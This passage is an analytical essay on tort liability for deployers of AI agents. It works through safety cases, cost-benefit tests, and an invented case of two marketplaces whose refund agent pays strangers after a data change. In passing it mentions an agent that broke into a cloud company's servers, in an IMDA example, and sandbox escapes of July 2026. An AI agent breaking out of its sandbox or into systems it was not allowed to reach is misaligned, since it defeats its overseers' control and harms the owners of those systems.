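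Certifiers also depend on the companies they certify. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, economists led by Esther Duflo compared pollution auditors whom factories chose and paid with auditors who were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. The randomly assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The AI AGENT Act's draft addresses part of this problem by excluding any certifier that a single provider or platform owns, controls or supplies with most of its revenue. But a certifier could still qualify while depending on each of three clients for a third of its revenue. Assigning certifiers at random would be a stronger protection.

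Standards also lag behind the agents they cover. If a certifier visits once a year and the supplier replaces the model every two months, the certificate describes the model in use for only about two months a year. Senator Warner's draft bill would also let the FTC accept registrations on the provider's word, with up to 180 days before anyone evaluated them. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* notes that the privacy and security arrangements the bill depends on do not exist yet.

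### Shifting the burden without ending the case

The best compromise is for compliance with a recognized standard to shift the burden of proof to the claimant but not end the case. The deployer would have to show that it followed such a standard, that the standard addressed this kind of harm, and that it applied the standard to the version of the agent in use when the harm occurred. The court would then presume that the deployer had been careful. The claimant could still win by identifying a reasonable precaution that the standard omitted, or by proving that the deployer complied only on paper or knew of a danger and ignored it.

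This rule would change little in an ordinary negligence case, because the claimant already has to prove carelessness. It would matter much more under a presumption of negligence, such as the stronger version of Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, because a deployer who proved compliance would shift the burden of persuasion back to the claimant.

That could be unfair to a claimant who has no access to the logs. A deployer should therefore get the benefit only if it hands over the records of what the agent read, did and was permitted to do. This condition would also discourage compliance that exists only on paper, since the claimant's expert could compare the certificate with the logs.

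Suppose the refund agent pays $50,000 on a $40 order and the marketplace produces a valid certificate. The seller can answer that capping refunds at the price of the order would have cost almost nothing, and should win even if the standard didn't mention a cap. If the marketplace had that cap and lost $40 to a kind of forgery nobody had described before, the seller would struggle to name a precaution the marketplace had missed.

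A deployer that followed no standard should not lose automatically either. A small shop that has never heard of NIST's framework may still have capped its refunds, limited its agent's credentials and read its logs every morning. The court should examine the shop's precautions more closely because it followed no standard, but give it full credit for those that worked as well as the ones a standard calls for.

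## A worked case of two deployers and one accident

Courts see all of a deployer's precautions together, and a deployer with a strong record on some may have nothing to show for others. Firm A and Firm B are invented marketplaces that both use the refund agent for 200,000 refunds a month.

Firm A ran 10,000 clean tests and paid outsiders to attack the agent, which produced a 300-page report. The firm then let the agent handle every refund from the first day, with no cap, and kept complete logs that nobody read. Firm B ran only 4,000 tests and a short red-teaming exercise, then released the agent in five stages over five months. Its agent could pay at most $200 of any refund, and an employee checked the case before paying the rest. Every week, someone read the logs of 250 random refunds.

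Both firms use a payment company's records to determine where to send refunds for goods bought in installments. One morning, three weeks after Firm A's launch, the payment company rearranges those records without notice. At both firms, the agent starts reading the wrong line and paying strangers. Each firm's agent handles about 200 of these refunds every morning, one a minute, and they average $2,000.

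At Firm B, an employee who is about to pay the rest of a refund notices that the names do not match. She looks at three more cases and stops the agent, 50 minutes after the first wrong payment. By then 50 strangers have received $200 each, or $10,000 in all. Firm A finds out after nine days, when somebody finally reads the sellers' complaints. Its agent has made 1,800 wrong payments worth $3.6 million. Assume that none of the money comes back and that the sellers sue both firms. (Firm B would be wise to repay its sellers, but suppose it fights.)

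### What a safety case is

Firm A's lawyers produce the 300-page report. Firm B's lawyers produce a nine-page safety case, a written argument that the risk of using a system for a particular purpose is acceptable. A safety case links that claim to evidence and states the assumptions behind it.

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Other dangerous industries followed, often after a disaster. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traces the requirement for British offshore safety cases to the inquiry into the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform. Lord Cullen, who led that inquiry, thought a safety case should first assure the operators themselves that they had been thorough, and second satisfy the regulator.

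AI developers have now borrowed the idea of safety cases. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks, and that UK AISI made them a research priority in 2024.

The main criticism of safety cases is that they invite their writers to argue toward a conclusion they have already chosen. In September 2006, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, killing all 14 people aboard. Its manufacturers had spent four years writing its safety case, for several hundred thousand pounds. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls his inquiry's findings that the safety case left 40% of the risks unresolved, including the fatal one, and that very few people at the aircraft's base knew it existed.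 He complains that the writers of such documents argued that an aircraft was safe when they should have examined what might make it unsafe.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that Nancy Leveson, probably the best-known critic of the method, makes a similar objection and calls the problem confirmation bias. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. In a review of Leveson's paper on the US Chemical Safety Board's website, Wilkinson replies that the paper shows the limits of safety cases but not that they fail. Major accidents are so rare that either view is hard to prove.

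Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable. He wants the people who run the system to produce them, to keep them short, and to argue that "the risks are controlled", not that the system is safe. A judge can also guard against the bias by reading the assumptions and unresolved risks before the conclusion, and asking who tried to prove the document wrong.

Feakins and colleagues also complain that AI safety cases mostly argue, at release, that tests found nothing bad. An aircraft is safe to fly because its engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not just because the test aircraft did not crash. Firm A's report has this weakness, since it describes many attacks on the agent but no decisions about how to run it.

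### Firm B's safety case in outline

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the main claim state the versions of the system and model, the tasks, the tools, the system's authority and the acceptable risk. Firm B's claim reads: "Version 3 of the refund agent, with its current tools and a limit of $200 per refund, may handle all our refunds. We accept an expected loss to sellers of up to $5,000 a month." Five smaller claims support it.

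| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No single mistake costs more than $200 | Daily record of the settings; a nightly attempt to pay $201 | Every payment goes through the same system |
| Harmful acts are rare | 4,000 tests and 92,000 refunds in the five stages, all clean | Future refunds resemble past ones |
| Employees notice a fault quickly | They caught 16 of 20 fake bad refunds | They stay attentive |
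| Someone can stop the agent within minutes | Three dated drills | A person with that power is always on duty |
| Refunds reach the right customer | Comparison with the payment company's records | Those records are correct, and the agent reads them correctly |

The accident violated the last assumption and cost twice as much as Firm B had been willing to accept in a month. The safety case was therefore wrong, but that does not by itself show that Firm B was careless. Firm B had considered buying a second source of payment records for $15,000 a month. It estimated that a fault of this kind would cost sellers about $10,000 before somebody stopped the agent, so the second source was worth buying only if such faults happened more than three times every two months. It recorded this reasoning and the name of the manager who accepted the risk.

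The safety case also lists the events that would invalidate it: a new model, a new tool, wider permissions, a changed refund policy or losses above $5,000 in a month. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) recommends tracking such events for AI agents, along with changed assumptions and remaining unknowns.

### What the cap is worth

A cap takes only a few minutes to set, but employees then have to check the refunds above it. Each firm has about 12,000 refunds a month above $200. At five minutes each and $30 an hour, checking them costs $30,000 a month.

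The cap reduces the loss from a harmful act from $2,000 to $200, a saving of $1,800. If there are n harmful acts a month, the Hand formula therefore requires the cap when

30,000 < 1,800 × n

which is true when n is above 16.7.

| Harmful acts a month | The cap saves | Saving minus cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $0 | −$30,000 |
| 14 | $25,200 | −$4,800 |
| 17 | $30,600 | $600 |
| 20 | $36,000 | $6,000 |
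| 60 | $108,000 | $78,000 |

When Firm A launched its agent, it did not know how often the agent would act harmfully. Its 10,000 clean tests showed, with 95% confidence, only that the rate was at most 60 harmful acts a month. It would have needed about 36,000 clean tests to rule out a rate high enough for the cap to pay for itself.

The Hand formula compares the cost of a precaution with the expected loss, which is an average over everything that might happen. If every failure rate seemed equally likely before the tests, the average is 20 harmful acts a month, which is high enough to justify the cap. A small chance of a very bad agent raises that average. Firm A's lawyer could argue that, on the same assumption, there was a 57% chance that the true rate was below 16.7 a month, so the cap would probably have wasted money, and civil courts decide what is more probable than not. But courts use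 that standard to decide facts, such as whether Firm A had a cap, and the Hand formula still uses the expected loss.

The margin at 20 harmful acts a month is only $6,000, though, and it depends on a debatable assumption about what seemed likely before the tests. A court should not find a firm negligent on that alone. When the rate is this uncertain, it helps to compare the two possible mistakes. A firm that adopts the cap and turns out to have a perfect agent wastes $30,000 a month. If a firm omits the cap and its agent commits 60 harmful acts a month, its sellers lose $78,000 a month more than the cap would have cost.

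The court should also consider cheaper versions of the precaution. Suppose only 2,000 refunds a month exceed $500. A $500 cap would then cost $5,000 a month and save $1,500 per harmful act, so it would pay for itself at four acts a month. On the same assumption as before, there was about an 85% chance that Firm A's rate was high enough. A firm with no cap has to explain why it rejected every version. Firm A could also have tried the cap for a month. If careful checks that month had found 200,000 clean refunds, the average estimate would have fallen to about one harmful act a month, and Firm A could then have reconsidered the cap.

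Finally, Firm A could have reduced the uncertainty about the rate by reading its logs, so it should not benefit much from that uncertainty. In fairness to Firm A, the court should not put the 1,800 wrong payments into the formula, because the question is what a reasonable firm would have expected at launch.

### Six questions for each file

A court can judge both files by asking the same questions in the same order:

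1. Was it reasonable to give this job to an agent at all?
2. Did the deployer use cheap, hard limits?
3. Did it match the agent's exposure to the evidence it had?
4. Could someone notice harm and stop it in time?
5. Did anyone act on the warnings?
6. Do records made at the time prove all this?

Choices that limit any accident, foreseen or not, come before choices that depend on somebody noticing the accident. Records come last because the deployer needs them to prove its other answers.

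Both firms do well on the first question. Clerks also make mistakes with refunds, and a firm can repay the money. Neither firm has to show that its agent is perfect.

Firm A's first problem is the missing limit. Citigroup had a similar gap in May 2022, when a trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares typed the figure into the wrong field and created an order for $444 billion. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that the London desk had no hard limit on the total size of such an order, although the New York desk had had one since 2013. A pop-up gave the trader 711 warnings but showed only the first 18, and the trader could override most of them without reading the rest. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader canceled the order, and it lost $48 million. The FCA treated the missing limit as a failure to take reasonable care in organizing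 and controlling the business. Citigroup settled, and the case involved financial rules, not negligence law, but the same reasoning would suit a negligence claim against Firm A.

Firm B ran fewer tests than Firm A but gathered more evidence, because it increased its agent's exposure in stages. The stages covered 2,000, 6,000, 12,000, 24,000 and 48,000 refunds, and no stage was larger than the number of clean tasks before it. If its checks missed nothing, Firm B had 96,000 clean tasks behind it by the time the agent handled every refund, compared with Firm A's 10,000. The roughly 140,000 refunds that Firm A's agent handled in the three weeks before the accident don't count as evidence, because nobody checked them. Staging could also have made the change in the payment company's records much less costly, though it would not have prevented the change. If Firm A had still been giving its agent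 1% of refunds, nine days of errors would have cost about $36,000.

After its rollout, Firm B could expect at most about six harmful acts a month from familiar kinds of refund. The cap would save about $11,000 on those, so the formula no longer clearly required it. Firm B still kept the cap, which turned out to matter. It did so because neither the tests nor the rollout had covered a change in somebody else's records.

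Firm A can show almost nothing it did to notice and stop harm. It kept complete logs, but nobody read them, so they could not have prevented an accident. Firm B's employee noticed the problem quickly. This was not just luck, because employees had caught 80% of the fake bad refunds and so would rarely have missed four real ones in a row.

Firm A also had warnings. Its log recorded mismatched names from the first morning, and the first seller complained the next day. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, ignored similar signs in 2012. Its software sent more than 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212, and the firm lost over $460 million. The SEC (2013), the US financial markets regulator, found that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, but the SEC still thought they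 had given it a chance to fix the problem. Firm A can't excuse itself by saying that the mismatched names were only log entries. Mukherjee and Chang would go further and treat an AI system's own predictions as a proxy for foresight. On that view, Firm A's defense would be even weaker if the agent had marked the payments as doubtful.

The last question is what each firm can prove. Firm A can prove that its red-teaming took place, but it has no record of why it launched all at once or who decided not to set a cap. It would be foolish to write one now. In *Carroll Towing*, Hand treated the barge attendant's made-up story as evidence that the attendant had no excuse for being away. Firm B can produce its dated safety case and records of its decisions after each stage, its audits and its daily settings.

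Some records also prove less than they seem to. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an agent's digital signature on a record does not mean the recorded action followed policy. Firm A may be able to prove beyond doubt that its agent made all 1,800 payments, but that does not help its defense.

### The verdicts

Firm A was negligent because it omitted a cap, a gradual release and any real monitoring. These omissions caused nearly all of the loss, though perhaps not all of it. In *Carroll Towing*, Hand reduced the barge owner's recovery for the sinking but not for the collision, which an attendant could not have prevented. Similarly, the sellers would have lost about $10,000 even if Firm A had been as careful as Firm B, so Firm A's negligence caused the other $3.59 million.

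Firm B would probably win, but its case is weaker because the agent paid 50 people whose names did not match the customers'. Blocking every mismatch would have delayed many legitimate refunds, since names often differ for innocent reasons, such as a gift or a company card. But a program could have detected a sudden rise in mismatches, and stopping the agent after ten minutes would have saved $8,000.

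A court should ask whether anyone had thought of this alarm before the accident. If Firm B's red team had suggested it or competitors were already using it, and an engineer could have built it in a day, Firm B could lose the claim for that $8,000. If the idea first appeared in the sellers' expert report, the court should suspect hindsight. Firm B would be more likely to lose under a law that requires it to prove it took all reasonable precautions.

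### Why one strong item does not replace another

Total spending on safety is not the test for negligence, so Firm A cannot defend itself merely by showing that it spent more than Firm B. The sellers can point to any precaution that would have prevented their loss, and the court asks whether that precaution was worth its cost given everything else the firm had done. Firm A's red-teaming helps its defense only if it made the missing precaution less useful. The red-teaming report covered how the agent resists fraudsters, which did not reduce the harm from a rearranged record.

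Some precautions can stand in for others. Because Firm B had a cap and could stop the agent quickly, it did not need a second source of payment records. Firm B could show this with figures, but Firm A has none. The cap and the quick stop also limited losses in different ways. Firm A would have lost $360,000 over the nine days with only a $200 cap, $100,000 if it had only stopped the agent after 50 minutes, and $10,000 with both.

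Regulators fined Citigroup over £61 million in total, even though its other controls and the trader's cancellation kept more than 99% of the mistaken order from reaching the market. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) also criticized the firm for testing each system separately but never how a trade moved through all of them. Firm A made a similar mistake if its red team attacked the agent without the payment company's live records.

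More evidence of the same kind would not have helped either. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) cites earlier work on why varied evidence may not be independent. If Firm A's 10,000 tests and its 300-page report both used an old copy of the payment records, they shared an assumption, and ten more reports based on that copy would have missed the same fault.

### If one fact were different

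Suppose that a week before the accident, a smaller change to the same records had led each agent to pay three strangers, and both firms had got the money back. This near-miss would make punitive damages against Firm A more likely, because the firm would have known of the danger and still left the agent without a limit. The PRA considered Citigroup's failings "all the more egregious" because of earlier incidents and repeated warnings.

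For Firm B, the result depends on what it did that week. The second source of records might still have been too expensive. But Firm B could have made ten trial refunds every morning and checked them before letting the agent continue. This would have prevented almost all of a $10,000 loss and, at an hour a day, cost about $900 a month. If Firm B only recovered the three payments and closed the file, it would probably lose. The SEC criticized Knight for the same habit of reacting too narrowly to earlier incidents and not considering their root causes.

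If the developer had instead replaced the model a few days before the accident, Firm B's 96,000 clean tasks would have come from an agent no longer in service, and its safety case would have expired by its own terms. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) recommends repeating a set of readiness checks after any change to the model, permissions or tools. Knight's disaster also began with an update. The firm installed new code incorrectly, which set off a defective function it had left in the system for years.

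If Firm B knew about the new model and left it in charge of every refund without retesting it, that was careless. The sellers would still have to show that this carelessness caused their loss. Firm B could replay that morning's refunds on the old model, if the developer still offers it. If the old model reads the rearranged records correctly, Firm B will probably lose. If it makes the same mistake, retesting on last month's refunds would not have helped. If the developer changed the model without telling anyone, the court would ask whether Firm B had any way of noticing the change, such as a nightly replay of old requests.

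The verdict changes most if Firm B is a pharmacy chain whose agent approves repeat prescriptions, with the same tests, stages and audits. It has no equivalent of the $200 cap, since a fatal dose can cost very little, and stopping the agent after 50 minutes would be too late for the first 50 patients. Having a person approve all 200,000 actions would cost about $100,000 a month at a minute each, which was not worthwhile for refunds. At $1 million per serious injury, however, the checks would be worthwhile if they prevented more than one injury every ten months. A pharmacist would probably need more than a minute, but even at five minutes each, the checks would only have to prevent one injury every two months to cover their cost.

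Firm B's file would therefore fail at the first question, because letting the agent approve prescriptions by itself on this evidence was unreasonable. *AI-GRACE* (2026) notes that when a system fails its evaluation, the answer may be to reduce its scope or not deploy it. The chain could let the agent prepare each prescription for a pharmacist to check. A safety case would still help the chain see the dangers. However, Sujan and colleagues warn that healthcare organizations, whose safety management is arguably less mature than that of older high-hazard industries, may treat the document as a formality. They suggest using safety cases in healthcare to set out the risks rather than to show regulators that a service is acceptably safe.

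## Whether proof of care should excuse the deployer at all

If Firm B wins its case, its sellers bear a $10,000 loss even though they had no say in the decision to use an agent. Some risk remains after a deployer has taken every reasonable precaution, and IMDA's working group accepted that an agent can do harm even when everyone involved was careful. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework for such cases.

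Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few American precedents define who pays for the damage that rogue agents cause, or how careful AI companies have to be. The Trump administration prefers liability to new safety rules. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". His statement leaves open whether a creator who took care should also have to pay.

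### Reasons to make a careful company pay

The oldest reason is that whoever profits from a risk should pay for the harm. In *Powell v Fall* (1880), an English case, sparks from a traction engine set fire to a haystack. The engine's owner had not been negligent but had to pay anyway. The court reasoned, in a passage Ramakrishnan cites, that if the engine earned too little to cover its damage, it was "mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed". Firm B could easily cover the harm its agent caused. If the agent saves 50 cents on each refund and the manual checks cost $30,000 a month, the firm is still $70,000 a month better off and could repay the sellers from less than a week's savings.

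Another reason is that victims cannot see inside the company. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that having to prove negligence or a defect is "an impossible burden" when the evidence is locked inside a few developers' labs. A court can reduce this problem without strict liability, by ordering disclosure or making the defendant prove its care, but someone still has to pay to argue the question. If each side in Firm B's case hired an expert for $20,000 to assess the safety case, the two experts together would cost four times as much as the loss, and a single seller who lost $200 would not sue. For small, routine losses, this seems to me the best argument against a due-care defense.

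The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has turned these reasons into a bill for state legislatures to copy. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted unexpectedly or against its design. The bill covers only companies that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run, and it exempts independent deployers.

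The exemption gives deployers less protection than it seems to, because it leaves every other law in place. People hurt in a catastrophe could still sue a deployer for negligence, and the deployer would still need its evidence of care. The bill's rule on contracts may help deployers more, because it would void any clause requiring a deployer to reimburse a developer for liability under the act.

Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026, to hold developers accountable for harm their agents cause, according to the press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill's title does not single out the largest developers. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. A marketplace that builds its own agent should therefore watch how the final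 bill defines a developer.

Both proposals concentrate on developers, which is a little odd given how American courts treat "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have generally imposed strict liability for these activities on those who use dangerous things, not on those who sell them. On that pattern, liability would fall on the deployer, who resembles the blasting company, rather than the developer, who resembles the dynamite maker. Few deployers would face strict liability for now, because the Restatement (Third) requires a highly significant risk of physical harm that remains even when everyone takes care, and it excludes activities in common use. A refund agent doesn't pose such a risk, and the use of agents in general may soon be common. This fits Ryan Calo's view that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers.

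### How much of an activity to carry on

The economist Steven Shavell argues that strict liability makes companies consider how much of a risky activity to do, as well as how carefully to do it. Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra miles put pedestrians at risk, but few judges would let a jury find the choice negligent if the driver drove carefully. A driver who had to pay for every accident would take the long route only if the view was worth the extra risk.

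The same thing can happen with refunds. Suppose 10,000 of the marketplace's monthly refunds are for secondhand goods. Even with every reasonable precaution, the agent wrongly costs the seller $200 in one out of every 250, while clerks would make no such mistakes. Using the agent saves the marketplace $5,000 a month and costs sellers $8,000. If proof of care excuses the marketplace, it will keep using the agent. Under strict liability, it would lose $3,000 a month and give the work back to its clerks.

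Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks this problem is especially serious for frontier AI. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that negligence law examines precautions but not the decision to carry on a dangerous activity. For failures caused by behavior that current science cannot predict or prevent, "there is simply no reasonable precaution" for a court to require.

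Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find the decision itself negligent. In the secondhand example, giving the work to clerks costs $5,000 and prevents $8,000 of harm, so Hand's formula requires it. That is correct, but the court would need to know that secondhand refunds were unusually risky. A seller who lost $200 is unlikely to find that out. The marketplace can learn it from its logs, and strict liability would give it a reason to look.

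### Reasons to keep the defense

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it makes a company pay for all the harm its activity causes, although the company receives only part of the benefit. Suppose the agent also gets customers their money three days sooner, which is worth 40 cents to each of them. The 10,000 secondhand refunds are then worth $5,000 to the marketplace and $4,000 to its customers, and cost sellers $8,000. The agent does slightly more good than harm, but a strictly liable marketplace would stop using it because it would have to pay sellers $8,000 to gain $5,000.

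The objection is much stronger for a developer whose model might help doctors, programmers and schools. Ramakrishnan imagines a chatbot that suggests a plausible but mistaken diagnosis to a doctor, whose patient then dies. A developer that had to pay for every such death might make the chatbot refuse difficult questions, even if its answers saved more patients than they killed. Ramakrishnan is more open to imposing liability without proof of fault when a chatbot plainly invents facts.

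Shavell and Weil's answer is to combine strict liability with subsidies for activities that benefit other people. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would work for AI, because a general grant would not stop a developer from disabling one risky but useful ability, and nobody could administer a separate subsidy for each ability. But a deployer like the marketplace knows what its agent is for and who benefits, and it can recover some of the value by charging for faster refunds or keeping customers who like them. The lost benefits are therefore a weaker reason to excuse a business deployer than to excuse a developer.

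They are a stronger reason to protect ordinary users. Alice, whose agent broke into a cloud company's servers in IMDA's example, earns nothing from the agent, could not have tested it and cannot spread a loss over thousands of transactions. Making her pay for the break-in would mostly discourage people like her from using agents. If she took sensible care, she should have a defense even if businesses do not.

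Negligence suits also expose what companies did. A claimant who must prove carelessness has to look for abandoned tests and ignored warnings, and the resulting bad publicity may deter a company more than damages do. Ramakrishnan gives this point limited weight, partly because it seems unfair to make an injured person investigate for the public's benefit. Claimants may investigate even when they don't have to prove carelessness, since evidence of serious wrongdoing can increase their damages.

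### Companies that cannot pay

Strict liability works badly when the harm exceeds what the company owns. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. It can choose among three safety programs. Since it cannot lose more than it has, its own expected loss is much smaller than everyone else's:

| Safety program | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's cost plus expected loss | Society's cost plus expected loss |
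| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, a developer that cares only about money chooses the basic program, even though the comprehensive one is far better for society. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer more reason to be careful, because good precautions might save it from paying at all. A company's lawyers can then tell its executives that following best practice offers some protection from bankruptcy.

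The figures support this argument only partly. The developer would prefer the advanced program to the basic one if it had more than a 60% chance of being excused. But a court that applied Hand's formula should not excuse a developer that chose the advanced program, because the comprehensive program costs only $150 million more and prevents $800 million in expected harm. Even if it were certain to be excused, the developer would not spend $200 million on the comprehensive program when its alternative costs $60 million. Neither rule is enough when the possible harm is this large. A small shop with $50,000 in the bank has the same problem on a smaller scale if its agent can move $1 million.

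### Is unexpected behavior foreseeable?

A deployer may argue that it should not pay for behavior nobody could have predicted. Two older British cases show how much the outcome depends on how broadly a court describes the danger. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. Two boys were playing there when a lamp fell in and exploded, badly burning one of them. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but the House of Lords allowed the claim because burns were an obvious danger of leaving lamps near children. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), an asbestos-cement cover fell into a vat of extremely hot liquid, which erupted a minute or two later and burned a worker. The court rejected the claim because, although a splash was foreseeable, nobody had known that heat would make the cover react this way.

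Knowing that agents do unexpected things does not make every type of harm foreseeable. A deployer cannot prepare for each unexpected act, but it can limit the harm any of them does. Because agents are unpredictable, a court should require general precautions, such as spending caps, narrow credentials and a way to stop the agent. It should require a specific precaution, such as an alarm for mismatched names, only if the deployer had reason to expect the problem that precaution addresses.

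This also answers part of Weil's argument. There may be no scientific way to predict what an agent will do, but a payment system can still reject a $50,000 refund. Weil's argument remains strong when no such barrier is possible, such as when an agent gives advice that somebody follows at once.

What counts as foreseeable also changes quickly. After the eruption in *Doughty*, no factory could claim that such an eruption was unforeseeable, and deployers of capable agents lost a similar excuse after the sandbox escapes of July 2026. Foreseeability can matter even under strict liability. The Future of Life Institute's model bill makes a developer that publishes a model's weights liable for five years, but only for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm. Such a developer could not argue that the model acted unexpectedly, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, and the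 two arguments will often be hard to tell apart.

### When deploying the agent is the negligent act

If nobody can make an agent safe enough for a job, giving it the job may itself be negligent. Courts have accepted this reasoning outside AI. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit Bessie Stone on the road outside her house. Lord Reid said that if people could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all". But Stone lost, because balls had left the ground only about six times in 30 years.

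For an agent, the comparison is between the harm that remains and the benefit of using it. Let V be everything that people gain from using the agent instead of the best alternative, and R the extra expected harm after all reasonable precautions. Deploying the agent is unreasonable if

R > V

The pharmacy chain from the worked case shows where the argument holds. If its agent saves 50 cents on each of 200,000 prescriptions a month, V is $100,000. At $1 million per serious injury, the agent must cause less than one extra injury every ten months, or one in two million prescriptions, for R to stay below V. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chain would need about two million tests without a failure to bring the expected harm that low. Checking the results would take a pharmacist about 167,000 hours at five minutes each, so the chain has little prospect of showing that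 R is below V.

Good logs and a quick response after launch cannot make up for a decision to let the agent approve prescriptions alone, but a pharmacist's check can, because it lowers R before anyone takes the medicine.

Taken too far, the argument would forbid almost every agent. The refund agent can't be fully tested either, but its mistakes are cheap and the marketplace can repay them. Human professionals have the same limitation, since nobody can test a newly qualified pharmacist on every possible prescription. A remote clinic with no doctor at night might use an agent to decide which patients need an ambulance. The agent will sometimes be wrong, but it may still save lives if the patients would otherwise get no advice. Besides considering whether the agent could be fully tested, a court should ask how severe and irreversible the remaining harm is and what would happen without the agent.

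Judges may hesitate to go this far. Ramakrishnan notes that they sometimes dismiss claims against an entire activity because they feel unqualified to judge it or because society accepts the risk, as with driving. Ramakrishnan does not think society has accepted the release of AI systems with a significant risk of dangerous, unpredictable behavior. Society will probably accept agents that handle refunds much sooner than agents that prescribe drugs.

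### Intermediate answers

A legislature does not have to choose between a complete defense and none. The rules below would treat Firm B's $10,000 loss very differently, assuming that each covers purely financial harm:

| Rule | Who bears the loss | What care is still worth to Firm B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence with a due-care defense | The sellers | It avoids the whole claim |
| Strict liability for developers only | The developer, if the loss is above any threshold; otherwise the sellers | It defeats a negligence claim |
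| Strict liability for deployers, with care as a defense to punitive damages and fines | Firm B | It avoids the extra penalties |
| Strict liability with compulsory insurance | Firm B's insurer | Lower premiums |
| Compensation fund | Everyone who pays into the fund | Little, unless careful firms pay less |

The third rule suits business deployers like Firm B best. The firm would repay the sellers without an expensive argument about care, and its safety case would still protect it from punishment. Firm A would have to repay $3.6 million and might also owe punitive damages, so claimants would still have a reason to investigate serious wrongdoing. The rule's main drawback is that some useful but barely profitable agents would disappear. Deployers would also pay for some faults they could not have prevented, so they should be able to recover money from a developer or supplier that was to blame.

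A harm threshold, as in the Future of Life Institute's bill, spares developers from strict liability for everyday mistakes. But the cutoff is abrupt, since 100 deaths would meet it and 99 would not. The bill also adds up the deaths that one developer's models cause over 12 months, so whether the developer is strictly liable for an early death may depend on how many follow. A more serious problem is that a threshold applies strict liability to the harms companies are least able to pay for. The case for strict liability is stronger for routine commercial losses below the threshold, which are small enough to repay and too small to justify a trial about care.

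Compulsory insurance partly addresses the problem of companies that cannot pay. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer compensate people injured by an insured car that was driving itself, and lets the insurer recover the money from whoever was responsible. An injured pedestrian does not have to work out whether the software or a sensor failed. A similar law for agents could require deployers to have insurance before they let an agent move other people's money.

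The premium would also give the deployer a reason to be careful. With the $200 cap, the refund agent's 10,000 clean tests were consistent with losses of up to $12,000 a month, or six cents a refund, compared with 60 cents a refund without the cap. If insurers based premiums on these figures, most marketplaces would adopt a cap even if no court required one.

But insurers need to be able to estimate the risk. Ramakrishnan argues that this is difficult for the developer of a general-purpose model because nobody can foresee all its uses. A refund agent has one use and a record of its payments, so it should be easier to insure. However, thousands of deployers may use the same model. If a faulty update cost 5,000 marketplaces $10,000 each on one morning, insurers would owe $50 million. Governments may have to share the risk of catastrophes. American nuclear operators must buy insurance and, after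 a serious accident, contribute to a common pool. Together these provide about $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide what to do about losses beyond that.

A compensation fund can pay people even when nobody can identify the agent that harmed them or when its deployer is bankrupt. The United States has used one for vaccine injuries since 1988, financed by a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents. Injured people do not have to prove fault, and Ramakrishnan cites research that credits protection from lawsuits with reviving the vaccine market. A six-cent levy on each refund would cover the highest losses that the marketplace's tests did not rule out with the cap in place.

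But a flat levy would charge Firm A and Firm B the same, and so reward neither for taking care. The fund could charge more to deployers whose agents cause more claims, and recover its payments from any that were negligent. Ramakrishnan also questions why a public fund should help only people injured by AI. New Zealand's fund covers almost every kind of accidental injury, whether a machine or a person caused it, and in return injured people largely cannot sue for compensation. It does not cover purely financial losses, so a similar fund would pay Firm B's sellers nothing.
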